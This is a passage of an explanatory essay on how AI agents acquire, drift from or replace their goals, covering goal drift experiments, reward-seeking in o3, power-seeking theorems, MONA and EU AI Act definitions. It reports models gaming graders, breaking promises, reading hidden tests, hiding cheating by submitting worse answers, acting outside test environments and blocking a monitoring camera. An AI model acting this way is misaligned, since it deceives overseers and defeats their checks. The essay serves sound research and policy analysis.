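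CoinRun's designers correctly rewarded the agent for getting the coin, but it learned to head for the end of the level, a goal that nobody had selected, including the agent. Shah and colleagues, who studied further examples in 2022, stressed that a correct reward does not guarantee the intended goal. This problem differs from that of a social media feed that promotes angry posts, which may be doing exactly what its score rewards.

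Later experiments trained agents on more than 100 different sequences of tasks. Salient features of the training environments strongly influenced what the agents pursued in new environments, and goals learned early could persist through later training.

### Drifting away from a written goal

A language-model agent receives its goal in words, so a user can specify that the goal is the coin rather than the right-hand end. But the agent may gradually depart from that goal during a long task, which is called goal drift.

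Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift by having agents manage an imaginary firm's investments in three-month steps. The agent's standing instructions gave it one goal, either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then received news stories about more successful competitors and emails from unhappy stakeholders, all of which favoured the other goal. If it began buying shares that served that other goal, further news stories praised the new strategy. None of these messages told it to change its goal.

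The researchers scored drift by comparing each run with one that had no such pressure. If an agent spent 80% of its budget on suitable shares without pressure and 60% with it, its score was 0.2. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the instructions only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to seek profits. Drift fell sharply when the instructions added that the assigned goal was the agent's "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the other goal.

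Some of this drift may have been a reasonable interpretation of a vague instruction. A human fund manager told to maximise profits, who then received many emails about emissions from the fund's own stakeholders, might conclude that they wanted both profits and lower emissions. Only the stronger instructions clearly ruled out that interpretation.

A second test is harder to explain in this way. Arike and colleagues tested whether a subgoal would take over from the main goal. They told agents to seek profits first, as a step towards cutting emissions, and to switch to the main goal once the fund reached a certain size. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of seeking profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in 240 runs, although in the hardest conditions it was slightly slow to sell shares bought earlier. Across the models, failing to sell old shares was a bigger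 problem than buying the wrong new ones.

The length of the task did not seem to be the main cause of drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with an equally long message that repeated one meaningless token, drift was much lower in most cases. When they instead replaced the agent's earlier replies with random text, drift increased with the number of such replies. This suggests the agents were partly copying the pattern of their own past behaviour, though most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

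### Taking over another agent's work

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the investment test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They scored drift at each step. When a fund was fully invested, its score was the share of its money in the wrong companies. During 30 steps of pressure to abandon profits, all the newer models stayed at or very near zero.

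The researchers then had the models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. Models that reasoned at length before acting did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. Some others could identify the correct goal but failed to pursue it effectively. In a longer version of the goal-switching test, several models invested new money correctly but kept the unsuitable shares they had inherited.

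This matters when one agent delegates work to another, because the second agent uses the record to learn what has been done, and the same record can lead it to continue a mistake.

Menon and colleagues also tested whether people could change an agent's goal by editing its instructions. After 15 steps, they replaced the profit goal with the emissions goal without announcing the change to the agent. The GPT and Gemini models switched, as did the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasoned at length. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profits. They may not have detected the change, and an announcement might have helped. Still, an operator who edits an agent's goal may have to check that the agent is following the new one.

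These models are now at least about a year old, so the results are a poor guide to how often current agents drift. They do show that a model that resists one kind of pressure may not resist another. Obedience to the operator didn't reliably predict resistance to drift either. Qwen3-235B was among the better models at following standing instructions when a user's message contradicted them, yet it readily continued GPT-4o mini's drift.

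Whether an agent should keep to its goal depends on how good the goal is. In another simulation, Menon and colleagues told agents in a hospital emergency department to put insured patients first, then pressured the agents to treat the sickest first. Most patients would presumably prefer an agent that drifted from its instructions and treated the sickest first. Menon and colleagues also warn that agents that hold firmly to their goals may be harder to correct.

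### Working for the grader

Training may also give a language model a goal that competes with its instructions. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's answers. The model may learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that instead of what users or developers want. Researchers call this reward-seeking.

Moving the coin would not prevent reward-seeking, because a reward-seeking agent would collect the coin wherever it was, as long as the grader rewarded coins. The agent would behave just like one with the intended goal until the grader's rewards no longer matched what the developers wanted.

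Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, deliberately created conflicts between what a grader rewards and what users prefer. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One set described a grader that rewarded double quotation marks in computer code and users who preferred single ones. The other set reversed these preferences. The choice of quotation marks doesn't affect how the code runs.

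Suppose the first copy then uses double quotation marks in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%. This difference of 40 percentage points is in the direction of the grader's preference. A model that followed users' preferences would show a difference in the opposite direction. The researchers trained these beliefs into the models instead of stating the preferences in the instructions, because a capable model might recognise a stated preference as a test.

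They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. This increase was clear in some tests and uncertain in others. The models' choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

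The longer paper on the same work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), describes a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and then faced a task that it could complete only by using the tool. The documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference to the grader's each time. The model broke its promise at these rates:

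| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version kept its promise when it had learned that the grader wanted honesty and OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished, so the 9% on its own would look like good behaviour. When the preferences were reversed, it usually broke the promise, about as often as it had before reading any of the documents.

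This is strong evidence about the o3 training run, but it may not apply to other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, whose developers publish versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The method also can't distinguish a model that pursues the grader's approval as a final goal from one that pursues it as a subgoal to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding further modification.

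### Why might varied training favour reward-seeking?

A habit can spread during training even if nobody rewards the habit itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses this with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. In a simple form, it is

change in the average trait = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*,

where *z* measures the trait, *w* is the success of each attempt, *w̄* is average success, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when attempts with more of the trait tend to succeed more.

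Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 20% of its attempts. Those attempts succeed 60% of the time and the others 50%, so average success is 52%. Suppose also that each round of training makes attempts more common in proportion to their success. The covariance between thinking about the grader and succeeding is 0.2 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.52 = 0.016. Dividing by 0.52 gives a rise of about 3 percentage points after one round, to 23%. If the success rates stayed the same, the model would think about its grader in about 91% of attempts after 20 rounds.

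*Trait Hitchhiking* found the same pattern in a small system where everything could be calculated exactly, though real training is more complicated. The reward depended only on the quality of an action, yet traits that were merely correlated with quality became more common, and traits correlated with poor quality became rarer.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, provides a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait spread. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* found something similar in a toy model, where reward-seeking could start out very rare and still dominate if training was varied enough.

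If an agent's 10,000 practice tasks are all CoinRun levels, running to the right can earn a reward in every one. If the tasks come equally from 100 different games, running to the right may help in only 100 of them, while working out what the grader rewards can help in all 10,000. The variety that would have taught the CoinRun agent to look for the coin could therefore create a different problem by encouraging an agent to work out what the grader rewards.

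However, doing what the developers intended would also help in all 10,000 tasks if the graders were accurate. Variety counts against narrow tricks, but it doesn't by itself favour reward-seeking over doing what the developers intended. Reward-seeking gains a clear advantage where graders reward something the developers didn't want, so better graders should help even if training becomes more varied. They might not remove the problem, because several motivations close to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible, according to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*.

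### Cheating at the assigned task

Reward-seeking is easy to confuse with reward-hacking, which means getting a high reward through actions the designers didn't intend. Meinke (2026), one of the researchers who tested o3, explains in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* that either can occur without the other. A well-known program for a boat-racing game hacked its reward by going round in circles to collect points, but it had no concept of a reward to seek. Conversely, a model would be reward-seeking without reward-hacking if it considered rigging a test but did the work properly because it expected the grader to notice.

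Evaluators have caught several models looking for information about how their work would be tested or graded. According to Højmark and colleagues, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. The model's interim submissions included code designed to expose details of a task's hidden tests. Versions of o3 searched for or read the program that graded them in up to a third of runs on tests designed to measure reward-seeking.

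A low rate of cheating doesn't show why a model behaved well. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found that models could learn to appear safe only in situations that resembled tests, or to alter a score they had access to. In some cases, these shortcuts became more common while the models' ordinary performance stayed the same or improved.

An agent that cheats may be pursuing its assigned goal by forbidden means, or it may be pursuing a different goal. The coding agent that considered using an administrator's password was pursuing its assigned goal by forbidden means, since the password would have helped it repair the booking program as the developer wanted. Deleting an inconvenient test makes the work look finished without helping the program's customers, which would suit an agent whose goal was a good test result.

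Even that evidence can be misleading. In the booking example, the second agent did what the lead agent told it to do, which was to make the tests pass. The lead agent had changed the developer's goal when passing it on. To find out what an agent is pursuing, an experimenter could make the assigned outcome and the score require different actions, much as Langosco and colleagues did by moving the coin.

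Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos that is harder to explain as excessive effort to complete the task. A model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This made the cheating harder to detect but didn't help with the task.

### Did the agents have goals of their own?

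In the summer of 2026, several incidents became public in which AI agents had acted outside their test environments without permission. Many news reports said the agents had gone "rogue", which suggests that they had abandoned their assigned goals for their own.

Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) argues that the word "rogue" is an unhelpful anthropomorphism. It draws on Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the best-known incident for METR and reported that the agents had been looking for a way to cheat at their assigned tasks. On this account, they were trying too hard to succeed at a test they had been given and had no separate project of their own.

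People also disagree about what the incidents mean for AI companies. In the newsletter article *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices*, Sam (2026) contrasts people who blame careless security and testing with people who think the models are close to escaping their makers' control. Sam says the leading companies broadly take the second view. Both groups could be partly right, since poor security can explain why agents were able to leave a test environment but not why they tried to.

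Cotra's findings count against the idea that the agents in that incident had unrelated goals of their own. But "excessive pursuit of the assigned goal" isn't quite accurate either. The testers wanted to find out whether the agents could solve certain problems, and an agent that gets the answers by cheating hasn't solved them. Its behaviour fits the goal of doing the task less well than the goal of getting a high score, which the testers didn't assign. The agents may not have chosen that goal in any meaningful sense. Training could have produced it, as it produced the CoinRun agent's habit of running to the right.

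## Does the line between selecting and executing goals erode as planning horizons grow?

AI companies now give agents work that would take a person days. Longer jobs leave an agent more to decide on its principal's behalf, and an agent that plans further ahead has more reason to gather resources before it starts. Both weaken the principal's control over the result, but neither by itself gives the agent a final goal of its own.

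### How long a task can an agent finish?

The best-known measure comes from METR, the organisation that caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, an agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task it should complete half the time, where length means how long a human expert would need. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, runs each agent six times on every task, and fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write such a curve is

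*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ),

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 12 hours and *k* is 1, the agent has an even chance at a 12-hour task and an 80% chance at a three-hour one.

METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at twelve hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had so few tasks long enough to challenge the model. In January, Cotra had predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought that was much too low. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty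 and colleagues, 2026), adds tasks that would take people far longer.

The trend in time horizons is better established than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with more uncertainty about the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The same proportional increase in task length can also add different amounts of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two and 30 minutes of human time. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

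Figures from work inside AI companies are lower. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, OpenAI's agents finished without human help 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. If we treat the two groups as three-hour and six-hour tasks and fit the curve above to October's figures, the 50% horizon is about 2.4 hours and the 80% horizon is about 17 minutes.

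That rough calculation agrees fairly well with *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026). Naam compares an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for leading models in September, extrapolated from METR's trend, with a central estimate of about 12 minutes for OpenAI's internal work, which is 133 times shorter. Some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone, which would make the agents look worse than they are. But most of the gap probably comes from the kind of work. METR designed its original tasks to be self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can check, so whoever wrote a task had already settled nearly everything its goal could have left open.

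METR's new tasks leave more to judgement. In one, models had to design evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing a useful evaluation requires deciding what is worth measuring, which is partly a choice of goals. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division in the company's own research, in which agents carry out well-defined tasks of up to a few days while people set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

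None of these figures measures how far ahead an agent plans. METR's hours describe how hard a task is for people, and agents usually finish several times faster. Even for people, time spent on a task can differ from how far ahead they plan. A programmer can spend 12 hours fixing one error after another without thinking beyond the next one, and someone may take ten minutes to choose a pension while planning forty years ahead. An agent could therefore finish longer tasks without planning further ahead, and an increase in task length affects the principal differently from an increase in planning horizon.

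### Choices the principal never made

Suppose the developer at the travel company asks for a complete system in which staff can book, change and cancel trips. The agent has to decide who may see a colleague's itinerary, which department gets the refund for a cancelled flight, and what happens when a traveller falls ill abroad. The developer has a view on each question, or would have one if asked, but the request covers none of them.

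If the agent has probability *q* of making each choice as the developer would wish, and the choices are independent, it has probability *q*ⁿ of making all *n* that way. Even with *q* at 0.99, this falls to 0.90 after ten choices, 0.37 after 100 and about 0.00004 after 1,000.

Whether the agent's errors are independent matters a great deal. In every column of the table below, the agent gets 99% of choices right on average. In the middle column, it understands half of its jobs perfectly and gets each choice in the other half right with probability 0.98. In the last column, it either understands the developer completely or misunderstands everything.

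| Number of choices | Independent choices | Half the jobs perfectly understood | All right or all wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

With 1,000 decisions, each column averages ten wrong choices. When errors share a cause, a flawless result becomes more likely, but the bad results get worse.

OpenAI's figures suggest that errors do cluster. If every hour of work carried the same independent risk, agents that finished 46% of three-hour tasks would finish 0.46², or 21%, of six-hour ones, but they finished 35%. The same calculation for March predicts 5%, and the real figure was 13%. METR found something similar with GPT-5 on tasks of around two hours. The model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. These figures measure how often agents finish tasks,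 but wrong guesses about what someone wants probably cluster too. For example, the agent that took its definition of night from an old support ticket would apply it to every route.

Most of an agent's choices also don't matter to the principal. A developer won't care what the agent calls a variable, and tests will catch many of the bad technical decisions. If only 50 of the 1,000 choices matter, the agent has a 61% chance of getting all of those right, assuming errors are independent. A person who hires a builder also delegates many choices and usually ends up with a house they can live in, partly because the builder knows what people want from kitchens and asks about the rest.

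The figure of 0.00004 is therefore far too pessimistic as a forecast, but a weaker form of the argument behind it still holds. As jobs get longer, the instruction determines a smaller share of the result, and the principal may never learn about most of what determines the rest. The goal is still the developer's in that the developer supplied it and can change it, but the agent has specified more of it.

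### Preparing before starting

Planning further ahead changes which subgoals are worthwhile. Suppose an agent that processes expense claims can earn one point a step, or spend five steps getting access to a faster system and then earn two points a step. With *N* steps remaining, it compares *N* with 2(*N* − 5), so getting access earns more points only if more than ten steps remain.

| Steps remaining | Start work at once | Prepare first |
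|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 6 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 20 | 30 |
| 100 | 100 | 190 |

Here the planning horizon matters more than the length of the job. An agent that always looks eight steps ahead compares 8 points without preparing to 6 with it, so it never prepares, even in a job of 1,000 steps, where preparing would have earned it 990 more points. Many reinforcement learners have no sharp cut-off and instead multiply a reward *k* steps away by γᵏ, for some γ below 1. With unlimited time, such an agent gains by preparing only if 2γ⁵ is greater than 1, which requires γ to be above about 0.87.

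Instrumental convergence is the thesis that a wide range of final goals share some subgoals, such as acquiring resources, staying in operation and keeping options open. For example, faster access would be just as useful to an agent cataloguing mosses as to one processing claims. Some preparation of this kind is harmless, such as writing a script to sort the claims. But if faster access depends on an administrator's password, a longer planning horizon gives the agent a stronger reason to use that password.

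*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) gives part of this thesis a mathematical form. In a simple example, a robot at a junction can switch itself off for good, or enter a corridor that leads to three rooms and stay in any one of them. For a very patient robot, only the final state matters. Four different scores can be assigned to "off" and the three rooms in 24 ways. "Off" gets the highest score in six of these and a room does in the other 18, so a patient robot scores higher by staying on in three quarters of the assignments. A robot that considers only the next step compares the scores of "off" and the corridor. Swapping those two scores turns every assignment that favours one into an assignment that favours the other, so the bias towards staying on disappears.

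The general theorem compares two actions. If the outcomes available through the first include a relabelled copy of those available through the second, then for any way of scoring outcomes, at least as many rearrangements of the scores favour the first action as favour the second. As a result, optimal behaviour for very patient agents tends to keep more final outcomes within reach.

The theorem requires a finite environment that the agent observes fully, an agent that acts optimally, and the right symmetry between the outcomes. It also counts every rearrangement of the scores equally, but companies don't pick goals that way. A warehouse, for example, would give a high score to a robot that switches itself off on command, and that is one of the six assignments where "off" wins. The theorem also doesn't describe the agents that training produces, because they are rarely optimal.

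Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines how far these theorems support the claim that AI may soon threaten humanity's survival. He divides the underlying idea into two claims, that many agents will find power useful for their goals and that they will "hence" pursue it. The second claim doesn't follow from the first alone, because an agent may never consider a useful resource, may find it too expensive, or may have learned not to take what it has no permission to use.

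In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow uses decision theory to show that, besides the bias towards preserving desires, a rational agent with randomly selected desires is biased towards choices that leave less to chance and give it more options later. He does not find a bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources or improving itself, and concludes that the results support Bostrom's fear of catastrophe weakly at best. The expense-claims agent seeks a resource only because the example stipulates that the resource doubles its earnings.

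Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, goes further, arguing that the definition of instrumental convergence is too murky to yield real predictions, perhaps beyond repair, and that even on its best interpretation the concept predicts the behaviour of AI systems badly. He also groups it with other categorical predictions made before there was any evidence, which have a poor record. The charge of murkiness is hard to sustain against Turner and colleagues, whose definitions are exact. The complaint about evidence has more force, because theorems about optimal agents with randomly arranged goals are weak evidence of how a language model trained to fix software will behave. In Szeider's experiment, for instance, none of the agents without a task asked for more capabilities.

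Whether an agent tends to prepare for its goal by acquiring resources depends on the goal, its planning horizon, its options and its training. Such preparation still serves the goal that someone gave it. But an agent that has obtained passwords or money, or copied itself, is harder to stop, so the person who supplied the goal may lose the ability to change that goal.

### Does finishing long tasks require wanting something?

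Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2023 that success at long tasks goes together with wanting things in a behavioural sense. Obstacles keep disrupting long plans, so a system that still reaches a distant target must notice when a plan fails and find another way to the same target. This behaviour counts as wanting, whatever the system is like inside. Soares considered it close to a contradiction to imagine an AI that succeeds at such tasks without wanting more.

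This is plausible if wanting is defined this thinly. A coding agent that finds the test server down, sets up another and finishes the repair has steered around an obstacle. But the outcome it steered towards may be the one the developer requested, and the agent may stop when the repair is done. The argument weakens the distinction between selecting and executing goals only if the system also steers towards an outcome nobody assigned, as the CoinRun agent did on a small scale, or carries its target over from one job to the next.

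One critic of Soares predicted that AI would manage tasks such as writing novels with foreshadowing while having no general goal that persisted across situations. He expected most real-world agency to come from scaffolds that repeatedly prompt the model to plan, criticise, act and summarise. On this view, the persistence comes from the scaffold, so a model that finishes a week-long job may have goals no more persistent than those of a model that answers a single question.

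Removing the scaffold's loop and task list could show how much persistence remains in the model, and that amount may change with training. When reinforcement learning rewards a model for finishing long jobs, habits such as rechecking the goal and retrying after a failure can move into the model, much as the small network in the Crafter agent absorbed sequences that the language model had previously directed. In the experiment that replaced task descriptions with "xxxx", models also continued from the record of their earlier actions alone. Which part supplies the persistence makes little difference to a bystander, who has to deal with the model and the scaffold together.

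A related argument is that inconsistent goals lead to losses. Suppose an agent would pay a euro to swap a ticket to Lisbon for one to Porto, another to swap Porto for Faro, and a third to swap Faro for Lisbon. Each round costs three euros and leaves the agent with its original ticket, so it loses more the longer it operates. In AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace argues that such losses give an agent an incentive to reform its own preferences, and can also lead designers and competition to favour consistent agents. She calls this a force, and other pressures can outweigh it. It favours consistency rather than any particular goal, so an agent that consistently did what its principal wanted would lose nothing.

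Yudkowsky and Soares later argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that advanced AI would end up with alien motivations. Carlsmith (2025) replies in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that an AI with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. This standard is less demanding than sharing human values, but long tasks make it harder to meet, because an agent that works for a month encounters more situations, including some unlike anything in its training.

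### Do longer runs fail in one direction?

If long-horizon ability came with strong wants of the wrong kind, an agent's failures should point the same way each time. Alexander Hägele and colleagues tested for this in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026). They ran models repeatedly on the same tasks and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much the results differ from each other. They called the share of error that comes from variance "incoherence".

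Suppose an agent should order 100 chairs. If it orders 110 in every run, the squared error is 100, all of it is bias, and incoherence is zero. If it orders 90 in half the runs and 110 in the other half, the squared error is again 100, but the average order is correct, so all of the error is variance and incoherence is 1. The first agent behaves as if it had the wrong target, while the second agent's errors have no consistent direction.

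Hägele and colleagues found that, across the tasks and models they measured, models became more incoherent as they spent longer reasoning and acting. Even on a single question, a model's failures were more random when it reasoned for longer than usual. Making models larger had mixed effects, and in several settings the larger models were more incoherent. The researchers concluded that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

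Two features of the measure limit that conclusion. First, incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a model improves. If squared bias falls from 9 to 1 and variance from 3 to 1, incoherence rises from 25% to 50%, even though total error falls from 12 to 2. Second, comparing results across runs doesn't show what happens within a run. An agent told to choose its own project might study mosses in one run and work on an algorithm in the next. The measure would record high variance even if the agent pursued each project single-mindedly.

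The findings do count against the idea that one hidden goal grows stronger as tasks get longer. Random errors are also easier for the principal to catch than shared ones. If five agents build the same feature and one deletes a test, comparing the five versions will expose the deletion. But if all five read the same old ticket, they will agree on the wrong definition of night.

### Ten thousand agents and one equation

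Longer work doesn't always give an agent more influence over what counts as success. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, proving that the equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up" and produce infinite speeds. If every agent ran for the whole time, the job took 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of agent time.

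People had set the goal long before OpenAI's result. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute chose the problem as one of seven with a million-dollar prize. The official description, by the mathematician Charles Fefferman, lists four statements, and proving any one of them would count as a solution. Two say that smooth flows always stay smooth, and the other two say that they can break down. The description left open which statement to prove, but it left almost no doubt about what would count as a proof. OpenAI's result came with a version that a computer can check.

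That kind of goal turns the arithmetic of unmade choices around. The agents must have tried a great many intermediate aims, such as auxiliary results that might lead to the theorem. A bad choice of auxiliary result wastes effort but can't make a false proof pass the checker. If each of 10,000 independent attempts had only a one-in-1,000 chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be

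1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99995.

Where a checker can reject every failure, more choices mean more chances to succeed.

It is less clear who chose the method of proof, the most important intermediate aim. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies seeing that work and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool could not have influenced its model. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied the central idea as well as the problem. OpenAI's account leaves open that the agents found the method themselves, but it would still have been a subgoal serving a target set in 2000.

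The official wording also mattered, because Fefferman's description allows a smooth outside force, and the agents proved that a fluid can blow up when such a force acts on it. Whether a fluid can blow up with no outside force was not settled until 20 November, when Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof, as Terence Tao relates in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026). A precise goal protects against bad guesses about what the principal wants only if it matches what people care about.

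A proof checker also doesn't check how anyone obtained the proof. If agents broke into another company's computers to speed up the search, the theorem would be just as valid. Checkable goals therefore address unmade choices much better than unwanted subgoals. Most work also has no such checker. For instance, it may take years to learn whether OpenAI chose the right research ideas to pursue.

### Shorter tasks and more review

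One remedy is to divide a long job into short pieces and check each one. Division alone does little about unmade choices, because 20 pieces with 50 choices each still contain 1,000 choices. Suppose choices are independent and *q* is 0.99, and a reviewer can tell when a piece contains an error but not where it is, so the agent must redo the whole piece. A piece of 50 choices is flawless 60.5% of the time and needs about 1.65 attempts on average, so the job takes the work of about 33 pieces instead of 20. If the reviewer saw only the finished job, the agent would need about 23,000 attempts at the whole job on average.

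Real reviewers also miss errors. A reviewer who corrects nine out of ten wrong choices raises the effective *q* to 0.999, which gives a 37% chance that all 1,000 choices are right. Reviews work best when they cover the important choices, so the developer would do better to approve a page of rules about refunds and privacy before the agent writes any code than to read 20 equal portions of code afterwards. Reviewing takes people's time, and Gwern's formula implies that this time matters more as agents get faster.

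Short tasks also remove the reason to prepare. An agent that works for only eight steps at a time, with no stake in the next task, scores lower if it uses five of those steps to get faster access. But something has to combine the short tasks, and if that is another AI agent with a long planning horizon, it can assign the preparation as one of them.

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed shortening the horizon during training instead. Their method, described in *MONA* (2025), is called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a later reward also strengthens the earlier steps that led to it, so an agent can learn to set up a trick now that pays off ten steps later. Under MONA, each step earns only its immediate reward plus a score from an overseer, who judges in advance how promising the step looks:

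training signal = immediate reward + overseer's approval.

The overseer may look as far ahead as they like, but the agent gets nothing for consequences the overseer didn't foresee.

In one experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, earning a reward if the program passed. With ordinary training, the model learned to write undemanding tests. Under MONA it didn't, because the later reward for passing was no longer credited to the step in which it wrote them. In another experiment, an agent on a grid was supposed to push one box into a hole while monitored by a camera. With ordinary training, it learned to block the camera's view with a box and then push in more boxes than it should. Under MONA, it pushed in one box and stopped. MONA prevented these tricks without anyone having to detect them first, which is an advantage over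 penalising each one as it turns up. The experiments were small, though, and those with language models had only two steps.

MONA can't prevent a trick that fits within one step, and it depends on overseers who can recognise a good plan. In the expense-claims example, getting faster access earns nothing immediately, so the agent will do it only if the overseer's approval for each preparatory step is worth more than the one point it could earn by working. An overseer who sees that the access depends on somebody else's password can withhold approval. But if the overseer withholds it only because they don't see that the access would double the agent's speed, the agent earns 90 fewer points on a 100-step job.

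The overseer therefore selects the long-range subgoals, and the agent learns to carry them out. A company could undo this division by keeping whichever MONA-trained agent brought in the most money over a year, just as dropping unpopular versions of Bengio and colleagues' Predictor would undermine its training.

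## Is the distinction useful for classifying AI systems, regulating them and assigning responsibility?

MONA leaves the choice of long-range subgoals to an overseer, but only in companies that decide to use it. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries that agrees common policy standards, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The OECD assumed that people choose a system's goals, and defined an AI system as one that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". In November 2023 its members dropped "human-defined" and wrote "explicit or implicit objectives" instead.

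The OECD explained that an objective is explicit when a developer programs it directly. It is implicit when people specify only a set of rules, or when the system can learn new objectives. The OECD's examples include a self-driving car that follows traffic rules without "knowing" that they protect lives, and ChatGPT, which acquired its objectives partly by imitating human text and partly from people's feedback. The OECD also wanted its wording to fit the rules that the European Union, Japan and others were preparing. It later proposed clarifications in a memorandum meant to keep the definition technically sound (OECD, 2024).

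The car would have satisfied the old wording, since people chose the objective of protecting lives even if nobody wrote it into the program. The CoinRun agent, which ran past the coin, is a better example of why the wording had to change. Predicting its behavior requires knowing the goal it learned, which no human defined. The drawback of the new wording is that "implicit" covers both goals that people left unstated and goals that nobody selected.

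The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, also refers to "explicit or implicit objectives". *Recital 12* of the Act says its definition of an AI system should be closely aligned with the work of international organisations. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) add that implicit objectives may come from training data or from a system's interaction with its environment. A company therefore can't escape the Act just because nobody gave its system the goal it is pursuing.

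The Act's definition also requires autonomy, but a small amount of executive autonomy is enough. Under the guidelines, a program that needs a person to type in its input can meet this requirement if the person doesn't control or exactly specify the output.

Who selected the goal still matters under the EU AI Act, because the Act separates a system's objectives from its "intended purpose". *Article 3* defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. In the guidelines' example, an office assistant program's objective is to answer questions about documents accurately, while its intended purpose might be to help one department with certain tasks. Article 3 separately defines foreseeable misuse, which includes misuse that results from interaction with other AI systems.

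A system therefore can't change its own intended purpose, even if it acquires a new objective. If the warehouse robot learned to drive to the queue instead of bay 4, its intended purpose would still be to deliver parcels. This is practical for regulators because reading a sales brochure is much easier than finding a goal in a network's weights.

### Grading systems on several scales

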